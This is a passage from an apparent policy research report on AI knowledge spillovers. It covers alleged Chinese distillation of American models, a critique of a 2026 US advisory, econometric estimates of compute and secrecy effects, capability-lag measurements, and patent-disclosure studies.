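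150,000 × 5,355 ≈ 0.8 billion tokens

0.8 billion / 4.3 billion ≈ 0.19

The last column of the table repeats the calculation with a much shorter reply of 1,000 tokens.

| Lab and period | Exchanges | Tokens, at 5,355 each | Multiple of the R1 student data | Multiple at 1,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, disclosed in February | 150,000 | 0.8 billion | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Moonshot, disclosed in February | 3.4 million | 18 billion | 4.2 | 0.8 |
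| MiniMax, disclosed in February | 13 million | 70 billion | 16 | 3.0 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 154 billion | 36 | 6.7 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 809 billion | 188 | 35 |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 123 billion | 29 | 5.3 |
| Zhipu, 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 18 billion | 4.2 | 0.8 |
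| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 65 billion | 15 | 2.8 |

On either assumption, DeepSeek's February total was less than a fifth of what it had used to train its own student models. Its July total was about 80 times larger. Alibaba's total is very large even if the replies were short, and if they were long, it would be more than 5% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3.

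But many of these exchanges probably never became training examples. DeepSeek used some of its earlier exchanges to grade answers. Zhipu used most of its roughly three million to clean up reasoning text it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion". A coding task can also take dozens of exchanges to yield one useful example. On the other hand, Anthropic can count only the campaigns it detected, and it has no count of the conversations labs bought from others.

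The September report also covers training in more detail than the February one. Anthropic says Alibaba converted Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning data for three generations of Qwen, from 3.5 to 3.7. It says SenseTime, best known for face recognition, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. A lab that asks Claude for help with its training code shows that code to Anthropic, so Anthropic may have unusually direct evidence in these cases. It hasn't published the code or the records, so outsiders can't verify these claims.

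It is unclear whether the models depended on Claude. Anthropic says that fewer exchanges than these labs collected produced significant gains in its own experiments, but it gives no figures. It also has an interest in concluding that the models did depend on Claude, because it has long supported limits on chip exports to China. In February it argued that the Chinese labs' rapid progress relied "in significant part" on American models and so was not evidence that the limits had failed.

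### The joint advisory of September 2026

The US government took up the accusations in April 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who promised to share intelligence with American labs. He also predicted that models built through distillation would prove unreliable as defences against it improved. According to TechRadar, the State Department sent a cable instructing diplomats to raise the subject with foreign governments and naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

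The most detailed official document is the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published on 8 September. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and the Shanghai start-up StepFun of taking billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, and say distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

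The agencies say they call it the core because of the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This suggests that the companies valued American outputs, but it doesn't show how much of their models' ability came from those outputs. A lab can collect billions of tokens and still get most of its model's ability from its own pre-training, and distilling reasoning into a model takes only a tiny fraction of the compute that pre-training does. The agencies don't say how much worse the models would have been without American data, which they would need to do to support the claim.

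The advisory's dates are a more basic problem. It says DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but most of the twelve didn't exist when DeepSeek released those two models.

| Models on the advisory's DeepSeek list | Released | Available before R1 (January 2025)? | Available by mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
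| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March and April 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Barely |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The other two names on the list, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match any product OpenAI has released. They may refer to GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, and GPT-4.1 nano, from April 2025. So at most about three of the twelve models could have contributed to the original R1, and none of those three are from Anthropic, Google or xAI.

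A more charitable reading is that the agencies meant the whole V3 and R1 families, since DeepSeek kept updating both. FDD mentions that some developers suspected the May 2025 version of R1 of drawing on Gemini. New versions of V3 came out until December 2025, so later ones could have learned from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the May update of R1 was too early for GPT-5, and three of the listed models still fall outside the advisory's own dates. Perhaps the agencies combined evidence about several DeepSeek models and attributed it all to the two famous ones.

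These mistakes make the advisory poor evidence about what went into R1, because they are in the part that connects particular teacher models to particular student models. They don't clear DeepSeek of collecting outputs, which OpenAI and Anthropic both reported from their own records.

The section on Moonshot lists gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so training on its outputs would normally break no agreement. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report doesn't mention this. It describes Moonshot as relying on Opus, a different Claude model, and the only lab it describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which gave up.

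The agencies call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the distilled data. The figure is easy to misread, but DeepSeek said on publication that it covered only V3's final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Buying 4.3 billion tokens of data at o1's launch price of $60 per million output tokens would have added about $258,000, or less than 5%. DeepSeek would have saved much more by not having to pay to develop the teacher model.

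The agencies say only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a cautious claim for such a specific document, and that being aware of the campaigns isn't the same as directing them. The same article criticises the agencies' advice that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

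### Could the Chinese labs have done without it?

Toner gave the senators a more cautious assessment than the agencies' in April 2026. She said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models and that it clearly helped them. But she thought several other factors were "at least as important" in their ability to follow so quickly, and that distillation was probably not the main one. Those factors included legitimate ones, such as real innovation by Chinese scientists and engineers, and illegitimate ones, such as hacking and insiders who steal secrets.

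Toner testified before Anthropic made its claims about Alibaba, which are roughly ten times larger than everything it had disclosed in February. A reader might now reasonably give distillation a bit more credit. But her main point, that it is unclear from public information how much difference the data made, doesn't depend on the number of exchanges.

Six days before Toner, Mahmood told the House committee that Chinese AI development was "largely founded" on distilling American models. He argued that distillation would naturally keep Chinese labs a steady few months behind, whereas independent innovation would not. But a lasting shortage of chips could have the same effect, and so could a regular flow of ideas through papers and new hires. Mahmood conceded that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

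ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, imposed the ban and accepted that it would slow the company's progress, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. Neither of Anthropic's reports accuses ByteDance of distillation. If ByteDance kept to the ban and stayed close to its Chinese competitors, distillation can't be essential for a Chinese lab. But ByteDance is far richer than Moonshot or MiniMax, so it can afford experiments that they would have to skip. Zhang expected the ban to slow the company down, which suggests that he, at least, thought distillation was very useful.

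Better evidence may come from Anthropic's new defences. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports an October update in which Anthropic said its safeguards had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%. If the Chinese labs depend on Claude, their next models should disappoint. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max came out too soon afterwards to tell, because Moonshot and Alibaba had probably gathered most of their training data by then. The labs could also switch to OpenAI's or Google's models, so even a clear result would show only how much they depend on Claude, not on American models in general.

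### China's reply and the charge of double standards

China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on it. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, adds that the agencies published no evidence. China's foreign ministry also called the claims unfounded, in a statement carried by ABC News (*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai didn't immediately respond to questions.

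The commerce ministry's claim that the accusations have no basis doesn't fit very well with its claim that distillation is normal, which comes closer to saying that the companies did it but did nothing wrong. *Global Times* had made a similar argument in June. Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Like the ministry, he stressed that distillation was common throughout the industry.

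In July the ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research and training. That is at least partly true. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 was trained partly on outputs from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, Nvidia has openly trained models on R1's outputs, and Meta reportedly distilled Qwen for its Avocado model. The big difference is that R1's licence allows anyone to use its outputs to train other models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models' outputs to build competing ones.

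American labs have also had disputes with each other. In August 2025 *Wired* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard practice. This was not an admission of training on Claude's answers, and labs have many ordinary reasons to use each other's models. But the dispute shows how hard it can be to tell normal research from a breach when a customer is also a rival. *Fortune* (2026) raised the same difficulty about Anthropic's accusations against Chinese labs.

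The charge of double standards is stronger on copyright. American labs trained their models on huge numbers of books and articles without asking the authors, and they argue in court that this is fair use, an exception in US copyright law. In June 2025 a federal judge accepted that argument for Anthropic's training on books, but not for the pirated copies it had kept in a permanent library. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. A company that defends training on people's writing without their consent is in an awkward position when it objects to others training on its model's output. The legal questions differ, though, because the authors' case was about copyright, while the labs mostly rely on contracts that their customers accepted.

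### What the law covers

Breach of contract is the most straightforward claim. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all say the campaigns they detected violated their terms of service, as Toner told the senators. But a contract binds only those who agree to it, and a lab that finds ChatGPT's answers on a public web page, or buys saved conversations from someone else, may never have accepted the terms. A provider would also have to prove its losses and then collect damages from a company in China.

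Trade secret law applies even to people who never signed an agreement, but it may not protect a model's answers. Toner thinks that a lab which uses distillation to recreate a competitor's training data "could potentially" be acquiring trade secrets by improper means. However, a company can't easily claim that something is secret while selling it to the public. Hidden reasoning is a stronger candidate for protection, because providers take deliberate steps to keep it from customers. How a lab got access would also matter, because the right to reverse engineer a product depends on obtaining it fairly, and opening an account under a false identity is hard to describe as fair.

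Copyright gives the providers little protection against distillation. American law requires a human author, so text that a model writes by itself generally has no copyright. OpenAI's terms also give customers whatever rights exist in the output. OpenAI would therefore have trouble showing that it owned ChatGPT's sentences, even if a student model reproduced them word for word.

Some of the alleged conduct could be illegal for other reasons. Opening accounts with stolen payment details is fraud whatever the purpose. But proving fraud wouldn't settle whether the training itself was lawful, and no court seems to have decided that question. The law therefore doesn't clearly support the House committee's use of the word "unlawful", at least as a description of distillation itself.

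## Comparisons across models: how fast ideas spread and how much stays private

Outsiders can't watch a lab train a model, but they can compare finished models from many companies. If one company's models keep beating others that used the same compute, that company may have a method the others lack. If every company gets better results from the same compute over time, useful methods may be spreading.

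In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) made this comparison for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most of their data came from a public leaderboard of open-weight models. They added closed models, using outside estimates of compute where companies hadn't disclosed it. Their main measure was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

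### Separating compute, time and company

Mertens and colleagues estimated this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the share of questions a model gets right, corrected for lucky guesses. The left side converts y to log-odds, which are 0 when y is 50% and keep rising as y nears 100%. β₀ is a constant.

The next term measures the effect of training compute, c, calculated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^0.79, or about 2.2. That would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%.

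The period effect, δ, is the improvement that all companies' models shared, at a given level of compute, compared with the first of three periods. The developer effect, ν, is how much better or worse a company's models did than those of small developers, and ten major companies each have their own. The remainder, ε, is specific to each model.

Both effects are easier to understand as multiples of compute:

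M = 10^(effect / β)

The period effect for July 2024 to March 2025 was 0.692, and 10^(0.692 / 0.789) is about 7.5. So a developer in the first period, which ended in September 2023, needed about 7.5 times as much compute to reach the same score as a developer in the later period.

### How much compute explains

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. They base this figure on two models. Compute accounted for 77% of the score of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top scorer in the first period, and 88% of the score of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top scorer in the last. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation. Developer effects explained 14%, and 47% was specific to individual models.

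The choice of those two models weakens the frontier result. Llama 2 wasn't the best model of its time, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, GPT-4 scores 126 and Llama 2 scores 113. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4.5's compute. Mertens and colleagues used an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, which is eight times Epoch AI's own speculative figure for Grok 4, a later model. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of that estimate, compute would still account for most of the rise in log-odds between the two models (about 2.1 of 2.5 points), but no longer for more than all of it.

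The figure for shared progress is much less stable. Mertens and colleagues also ran the regression on the major developers alone, and then on the larger and smaller halves of their models. Applying the same formula to those results gives very different figures.

| Models in the regression | β | Last period effect | Shared progress, as a multiple of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.789 | 0.692 | 7.5 |
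| 122 from major developers | 0.885 | 0.307 (not significant) | 2.2 |
| Their 61 smaller models | 1.096 | 0.257 (not significant) | 1.7 |
| Their 61 larger models | 0.467 | 0.799 | 51 |

The last row is the closest to the frontier labs, but errors in the compute estimates for closed models could easily have lowered its β and inflated the result. We can be fairly confident that models became more efficient, but not that the gain at the frontier was 7.5-fold. In the full sample, the middle period's effect was already equivalent to using 7.8 times the compute, so on average models gained no further efficiency after mid-2024.

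This apparent halt results partly from which models the study includes. Mertens and colleagues left ten reasoning models, including o1, out of their main results because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. The main results therefore omit reasoning, the most important new method of the period. Adding these models made frontier progress less dependent on compute, though compute remained the largest factor.

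A period effect also can't show whether companies came to share an improvement through a spillover, where one lab invents a method and the others copy it. The effect would be the same if they all discovered the method separately or all started training for this type of test.

### What developer effects measure

Nvidia and Microsoft have the largest developer effects. Their models did as well as a small developer's models trained with about 61 times as much compute. This figure compares them with small developers, not one frontier lab with another. The formula gives multiples of about 10 for OpenAI, 9 for Anthropic and 13 for xAI, but none of these three effects is statistically significant. OpenAI's true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 to several hundred, so these results are almost no help in estimating how much the leading labs gain from their secrets.

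Nvidia and Microsoft are also odd examples of secrecy. Mertens and colleagues traced the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15% on the test. The compute it needed fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 operations for a Google model to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down its own model with 15 billion parameters, then training the smaller version on 94 billion tokens with the larger one as its teacher:

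6 × 4 billion × 94 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²¹ operations

This is very close to 10^21.4, so the study seems to have counted only that last stage. The larger model had been trained on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 300 times as much compute. Minitron needed so little because Nvidia had already trained its teacher. Nvidia also published the method and the weights.

Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text written by OpenAI's models. The study includes good teacher models in a company's "secret sauce", along with its datasets, engineering and training methods. Access to a rival's outputs could therefore raise a developer effect as much as a private discovery would. Learning more from another company might even make a developer look more inventive.

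The developer effects probably miss some secrets. Each company has a single effect for the whole sample, so a method it invented in 2024 would show up mostly as unexplained success for its later models. These model-specific differences are large. Within a company, models at the 90th percentile used their compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, and 186 times as efficiently on a mathematics test. New private methods could explain some of the difference, but so could specialising in the tested subject, or luck.

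### How quickly rivals rebuilt o1

Another way to measure how fast ideas spread is to time how long other labs take to rebuild a particular advance. OpenAI's o1 is the best recent case because it was a recognisably new kind of model. OpenAI released a preview and a smaller version, o1-mini, on 12 September 2024.

| Reasoning model | Announced | Days after the o1 preview |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
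| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| xAI's Grok 3 mini | 19 February 2025 | 160 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 194 |
| Mistral's Magistral | 10 June 2025 | 271 |

Five companies had announced reasoning models within about nine months, and DeepSeek had a preview in ten weeks, but these dates don't show when each company learned the method. Epoch AI had heard that Anthropic rebuilt reasoning models within about two weeks. If so, Anthropic looks slow in the table because it took another five months to turn its version into a product, or to decide to release it. "Rebuilt" could mean anything from a small working experiment to a model as good as o1.

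The starting date is just as uncertain. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. Buck and Anders estimate that OpenAI kept the work secret for about ten months. If so, Anthropic's lag was about ten and a half months from the start of that work, two weeks from the announcement, and more than five months from one product to the other. The first figure best indicates how well OpenAI kept its secret, and the second shows how fast Anthropic could react once it knew there was something to copy.

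Some labs also had a head start. DeepSeek had already published GRPO when o1 came out, so it didn't do all the work for R1 in those 130 days.

### AlphaFold 2 and the value of knowing

The dates are clearer for DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 and its academic rival, RoseTTAFold. The academic team published RoseTTAFold about seven months after DeepMind first presented AlphaFold 2. DeepMind's detailed paper came out the same day, so the team couldn't have worked from it. They knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention and predicted a structure directly from related protein sequences, but they didn't know how DeepMind had scored errors during training.

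Epoch AI estimated from a published chart that RoseTTAFold's predicted protein shapes matched the real ones with an average score of 80.3%, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. That put RoseTTAFold about twice as far from a perfect score. The academics who built it reproduced most of AlphaFold 2's advance without knowing the details of its method, but those details may well account for the remaining ten-point gap.

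An announcement helps rivals partly because it changes how they interpret their own failures. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that an approach can work at all, and that an attempt at a workable approach still fails three times in ten. After one failure, the chance that the approach works is:

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%

Many labs would drop an approach after a failed attempt. But if a rival has already shown that the approach works, the failure only means that something was wrong with the attempt, so it makes sense to look for the mistake and try again.

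But knowing that something is possible doesn't give a lab the means to do it. Everyone could see in March 2023 that GPT-4 was possible, yet no Chinese model overtook it until May 2024, according to Epoch AI. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, five times as many as R1. A lab that already had a strong ordinary model could add reasoning with relatively little compute, but matching GPT-4's scale required a large amount. These famous cases also make replication look faster than it generally is, because nobody keeps a list of advances that rivals tried and failed to copy.

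### How far behind the followers are

Measurements of capability lags cover many more models than these case studies do. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available and measures how long ago the leading American model last scored no more than one point above it. It compares open-weight models with closed ones in a similar way, but counts the open model as having caught up unless the closed model's lead is statistically significant. Raschka's simpler count doesn't account for uncertainty in the scores.

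The choice of tests also makes a big difference. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 tests, eight of them private. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's estimate for cyber skills.

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Chinese behind American models, 2023 to December 2025 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
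| Open behind closed models, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Open behind closed models, public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Open behind closed models, private tests (same source) | 8–10 months |
| Open behind closed models, cyber skills, August 2026 (Semafor) | 4–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
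| Amazon Ergo, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 177 days |

The first two rows overlap heavily because nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3 on Epoch AI's index. By April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had passed both o3 and the original GPT-5. The leading American models had also improved by then, so the Chinese labs still trailed.

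The difference between results on private and public tests suggests followers are further behind than the usual figures imply. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers may work harder to raise their scores on public tests. Epoch AI's figures, like Raschka's, leave out unreleased models.

A follower's lag also depends on when someone measures it, and it is smallest on release day. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days to 93 in the month after Moonshot released its weights, although the model hadn't changed. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind at release, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind.

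Because labs release models only every few weeks or months, the follower's score usually falls between two of the leader's. On Epoch AI's index, for example, R1 falls between o1-mini, released 130 days earlier, and the full o1, released only 34 days earlier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 notes that measuring from the leader's next model up understates the lag, while measuring from the next one down overstates it, and prefers to fit smooth lines to both sets of scores.

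Even a perfectly measured lag would reflect several causes. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, distinguish Chinese labs' own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States, including smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and returning researchers. Only some of these spread ideas, so if China obtained more chips, the lag could shrink even if American labs kept their secrets just as well as before.

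### Can ideas make up for a tenth of the compute?

In its essay on keeping up with the frontier, Epoch AI argues that spillovers can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute. A new method narrows the gap between two labs only if the lab with less compute benefits more. If the method doubles the efficiency of both, the other lab still has ten times as much effective compute (compute multiplied by how efficiently the lab uses it).

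Labs with less compute have a stronger motive to invent methods that save it, and they lose less when a risky training run fails. But richer labs can test more ideas and pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Some inventions, such as the transformer, also save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so labs with the most chips benefit most.

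Even if a follower understood a new model's methods on the day it came out, it would still need time to train its own model. Epoch AI assumes this takes three months, during which the leaders continue to improve. The leaders can also copy the followers. Epoch AI thinks that distillation helps followers more than either inventing or copying, but that it probably narrows a tenfold gap only several-fold.

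A tenfold gap in compute does not appear to be decisive, since DeepSeek and Moonshot would otherwise have been much further behind. DeepSeek's R1 took only about a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI speculatively estimates for o1. A year later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, less than two points below GPT-5, with an estimated eleventh of GPT-5's training compute. It came out less than six months after GPT-5.

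How much further depends on how fast everyone is improving. Suppose ideas spread instantly, and the follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4 in July 2025, Epoch AI's estimates imply that the largest training runs grew about 3.9-fold a year. A 7.5-fold gain in efficiency over the 19.5 months between the middles of Mertens and colleagues' first and last periods is about 3.5-fold a year. Together:

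Growth in effective compute: 3.9 × 3.5 ≈ 13.6-fold a year

Expected lag: 12 × log(10) / log(13.6) ≈ 10.6 months

The same calculation shows what gap in effective compute would produce the lags that people have measured.

| Lag | Implied gap in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.4-fold |
| 7 months | 4.6-fold |
| 8–10 months, as on private tests | 5.7- to 8.8-fold |
| 10.6 months | 10-fold |

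Followers have about a tenth of the leaders' compute, but on the usual tests they do as well as if they had between a fifth and two-fifths. This advantage, a factor of roughly two to four, is about what Epoch AI guesses distillation provides. Most of it disappears on private tests.

But the calculation relies on an efficiency estimate that leaves out reasoning models. Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained 14 index points a year since o1's preview, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If growth in effective compute has sped up by the same proportion, a tenfold compute gap would cause a lag of only about four and a half months. Followers would be about where their compute alone would put them, and R1 and Kimi K2.5 would be less impressive exceptions.

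So the short lags are compatible with Epoch AI's conclusion, but they don't prove it. Followers can reach the frontier of a few months earlier with a tenth of the compute, but they haven't overtaken the leaders. Epoch AI doesn't rule out that another breakthrough as large as reasoning could let followers overtake them. It also expects the leaders' models to speed up the leaders' research, which could widen the gap again.

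Moonshot appears to consider compute essential. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot normally goes about six months between major releases, and expects this to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Such a delay would be useful evidence of how much compute matters, because Moonshot's researchers would still know everything they know now. But if American labs cut off distillation at the same time, it would be hard to tell which loss had slowed Moonshot down.

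## Whether less publishing caused more wasteful rediscovery

A lab that matches a leader's model four months later may have spent much of that time repeating the leader's experiments. Some repetition would happen even if every lab published freely, so the question is whether labs now waste a larger share of their research on rediscovery because the leading labs stopped publishing their best training methods after 2022.

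### What a measurement would need

Let w be the share of research spending that goes on wasteful duplication, meaning repeats that weren't worth their cost. A researcher testing the claim would need w for a year before the decline, such as 2021, and for a recent one, such as 2025. She would also have to estimate what w would have been in 2025 if labs had gone on publishing as before:

effect of less publishing = actual w in 2025 − w in 2025 with open publishing

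Suppose w rose from 10% to 25%, but would have reached 20% anyway because more labs were working on the same problems. Secrecy would then account for only 5 points of the 15-point rise.

To measure w, someone would have to randomly sample experiments from several labs' logs, find out which ones another lab had already done, and judge whether the repeats were worth doing. Outsiders can't do this because labs keep their logs secret. Google may be in the best position to try, because it merged its two main AI teams in 2023 and presumably has records of what each did while they worked separately. Epoch AI's public estimates of lab spending separate experiments from final training runs, but not new experiments from repeated ones.

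There is better causal evidence from other fields, where a law or an experimenter changed how much inventors disclosed.

### Patents that became public sooner

The US patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted a patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. The American Inventors Protection Act required it to publish most applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. Congress passed the law partly because it thought secrecy was causing duplicated research.

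Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, tested whether the law worked by counting how often each patent later blocked someone else's application. A patent blocks an application when an examiner cites it as a reason to reject a claim as already known or obvious. If earlier publication helps inventors avoid duplicating each other's work, a patent published sooner should block fewer applications.

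Their main comparison used 17,382 patents filed in the month before or after the change by applicants who sought protection only in the United States. Patents filed just after the change blocked about 10–13% fewer claims in the United States and 5–10% fewer in Europe. A second comparison, of American patents with European patents on the same inventions, showed a drop of about 7% in Europe. A third, of American patents with and without foreign counterparts, showed a drop of 3–5%.

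Applicants who didn't file abroad could keep their applications secret, and about 15% of those eligible did. Lück and colleagues matched the patents from these secret applications with similar ones from before the reform and found no significant change in blocking. This makes it more likely that publication caused the drop in the main sample.

But fewer blocked applications don't necessarily mean less duplicated research. An inventor might spend two years on a project, then find a newly published patent and decide not to file. There would be one fewer blocked application, but just as much wasted work. Lück and colleagues allowed for this by assuming, in their lowest estimate, that the reform saved only paperwork. At ten hours for each of 490,000 avoided rejections, that comes to 4.9 million hours over nine years. If companies had instead moved 5–10% of their research into new areas, the benefit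 would have been billions of dollars a year, though Lück and colleagues thought the true figure was surely lower.

In *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2022), Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu studied how the same reform changed the direction of research. They compared 316,563 American patents with their European equivalents, which the European Patent Office had always published after 18 months. They measured each patent's technological overlap with patents that other organisations filed in the same field 19 to 36 months later. Each patent therefore had a range of overlaps, from those with distantly related patents to those with near copies.

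After the reform, overlap fell by 2.1% at the 95th percentile, among the most similar patents, but rose by 12% at the median. Inventors seem to have moved away from what their closest rivals had already done, while borrowing more from work that was merely related. Other inventors also cited the American patents sooner, and 14.7% more often over ten years.

These reductions in overlap are small for such a large change in disclosure. The reform brought publication forward by about a year and a half on average, according to the 2023 version of the study. Google DeepMind's reported embargo on some papers is shorter, at six months, though that is a long time in AI.

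The reform's effect on research spending is disputed. Hegde and colleagues found that companies whose fields had the longest delays, and so gained the most from earlier publication, increased their spending. A company whose patents came out about 16 months sooner than average raised its research spending by 4%. But Valentine's *Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?* (2019) found that companies put fewer resources into research after the same reform. If Valentine is right, duplication may have fallen partly because companies did less research overall.

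Patents also differ from AI papers because a company that publishes a patent application can still get a legal monopoly on the invention, while a lab that publishes a training method usually gets no such protection. Even if publishing patent applications earlier encouraged research, a return to open publishing might discourage AI research.

### Inventions kept secret in wartime

The United States ran something closer to the opposite experiment during the Second World War. The patent office ordered inventors to keep secret more than 11,000 applications, about one in every 25 filed, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for a few months.

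Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to estimate how secrecy affected later research. He compared secret patents with other patents of the same type and year, then checked how the gap changed with the length of secrecy. Among companies outside the government's wartime research programme, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, relative to comparable patents that had never been secret. The gap was largest in citations from patents filed three to four years later, and then faded. Gross concludes that long secrecy deprived the country of a generation of follow-on inventions, but that the ideas were not permanently lost to later inventors.

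He found no such effect for companies in the wartime research programme. These companies could ask permission to share secret inventions with other approved firms, so private sharing may have partly replaced publication. This gives some support to the view that job moves and conversation do the same for AI labs, although the companies had official permission to share and AI researchers mostly don't.

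Gross measured how much inventors built on earlier work, not how often they repeated it. If nobody else was working on a problem, secrecy could reduce follow-on research without causing any duplication. In the idea production function, his results concern the stock of ideas that researchers can use, and give little evidence about how much their efforts overlap.

The orders also prevented owners of secret inventions from patenting them and often from selling them. Almost no new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the chemical company Du Pont's 1944 and 1946 catalogues, compared with about 10% of other new terms. An AI lab can keep a method secret and still sell a model made with it, so secrecy probably does less damage to the lab's incentive to invent.

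### Sharing unfinished work

A randomised experiment gives the most direct evidence of how disclosure changes a search for solutions. For *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (2015), Boudreau and Lakhani recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a website that runs programming contests, and asked them all to write a fast and accurate program for analysing genetic sequences. A computer scored each submission.

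Boudreau and Lakhani divided the participants at random into three groups of similar skill. In one, nobody could see anyone else's code during the two-week contest. In another, everyone could see each submission as soon as it arrived. The third group worked privately for a week and then shared everything.

| | No sharing during the contest | Sharing from the second week | Immediate sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
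| People who submitted code | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score, out of 100 | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The group with immediate sharing got the best result from far less work. Its active members reported spending 10.0 hours each, compared with 14.1 in the group without sharing. If the 60% who answered the survey were typical, that makes about 330 hours in total against 650:

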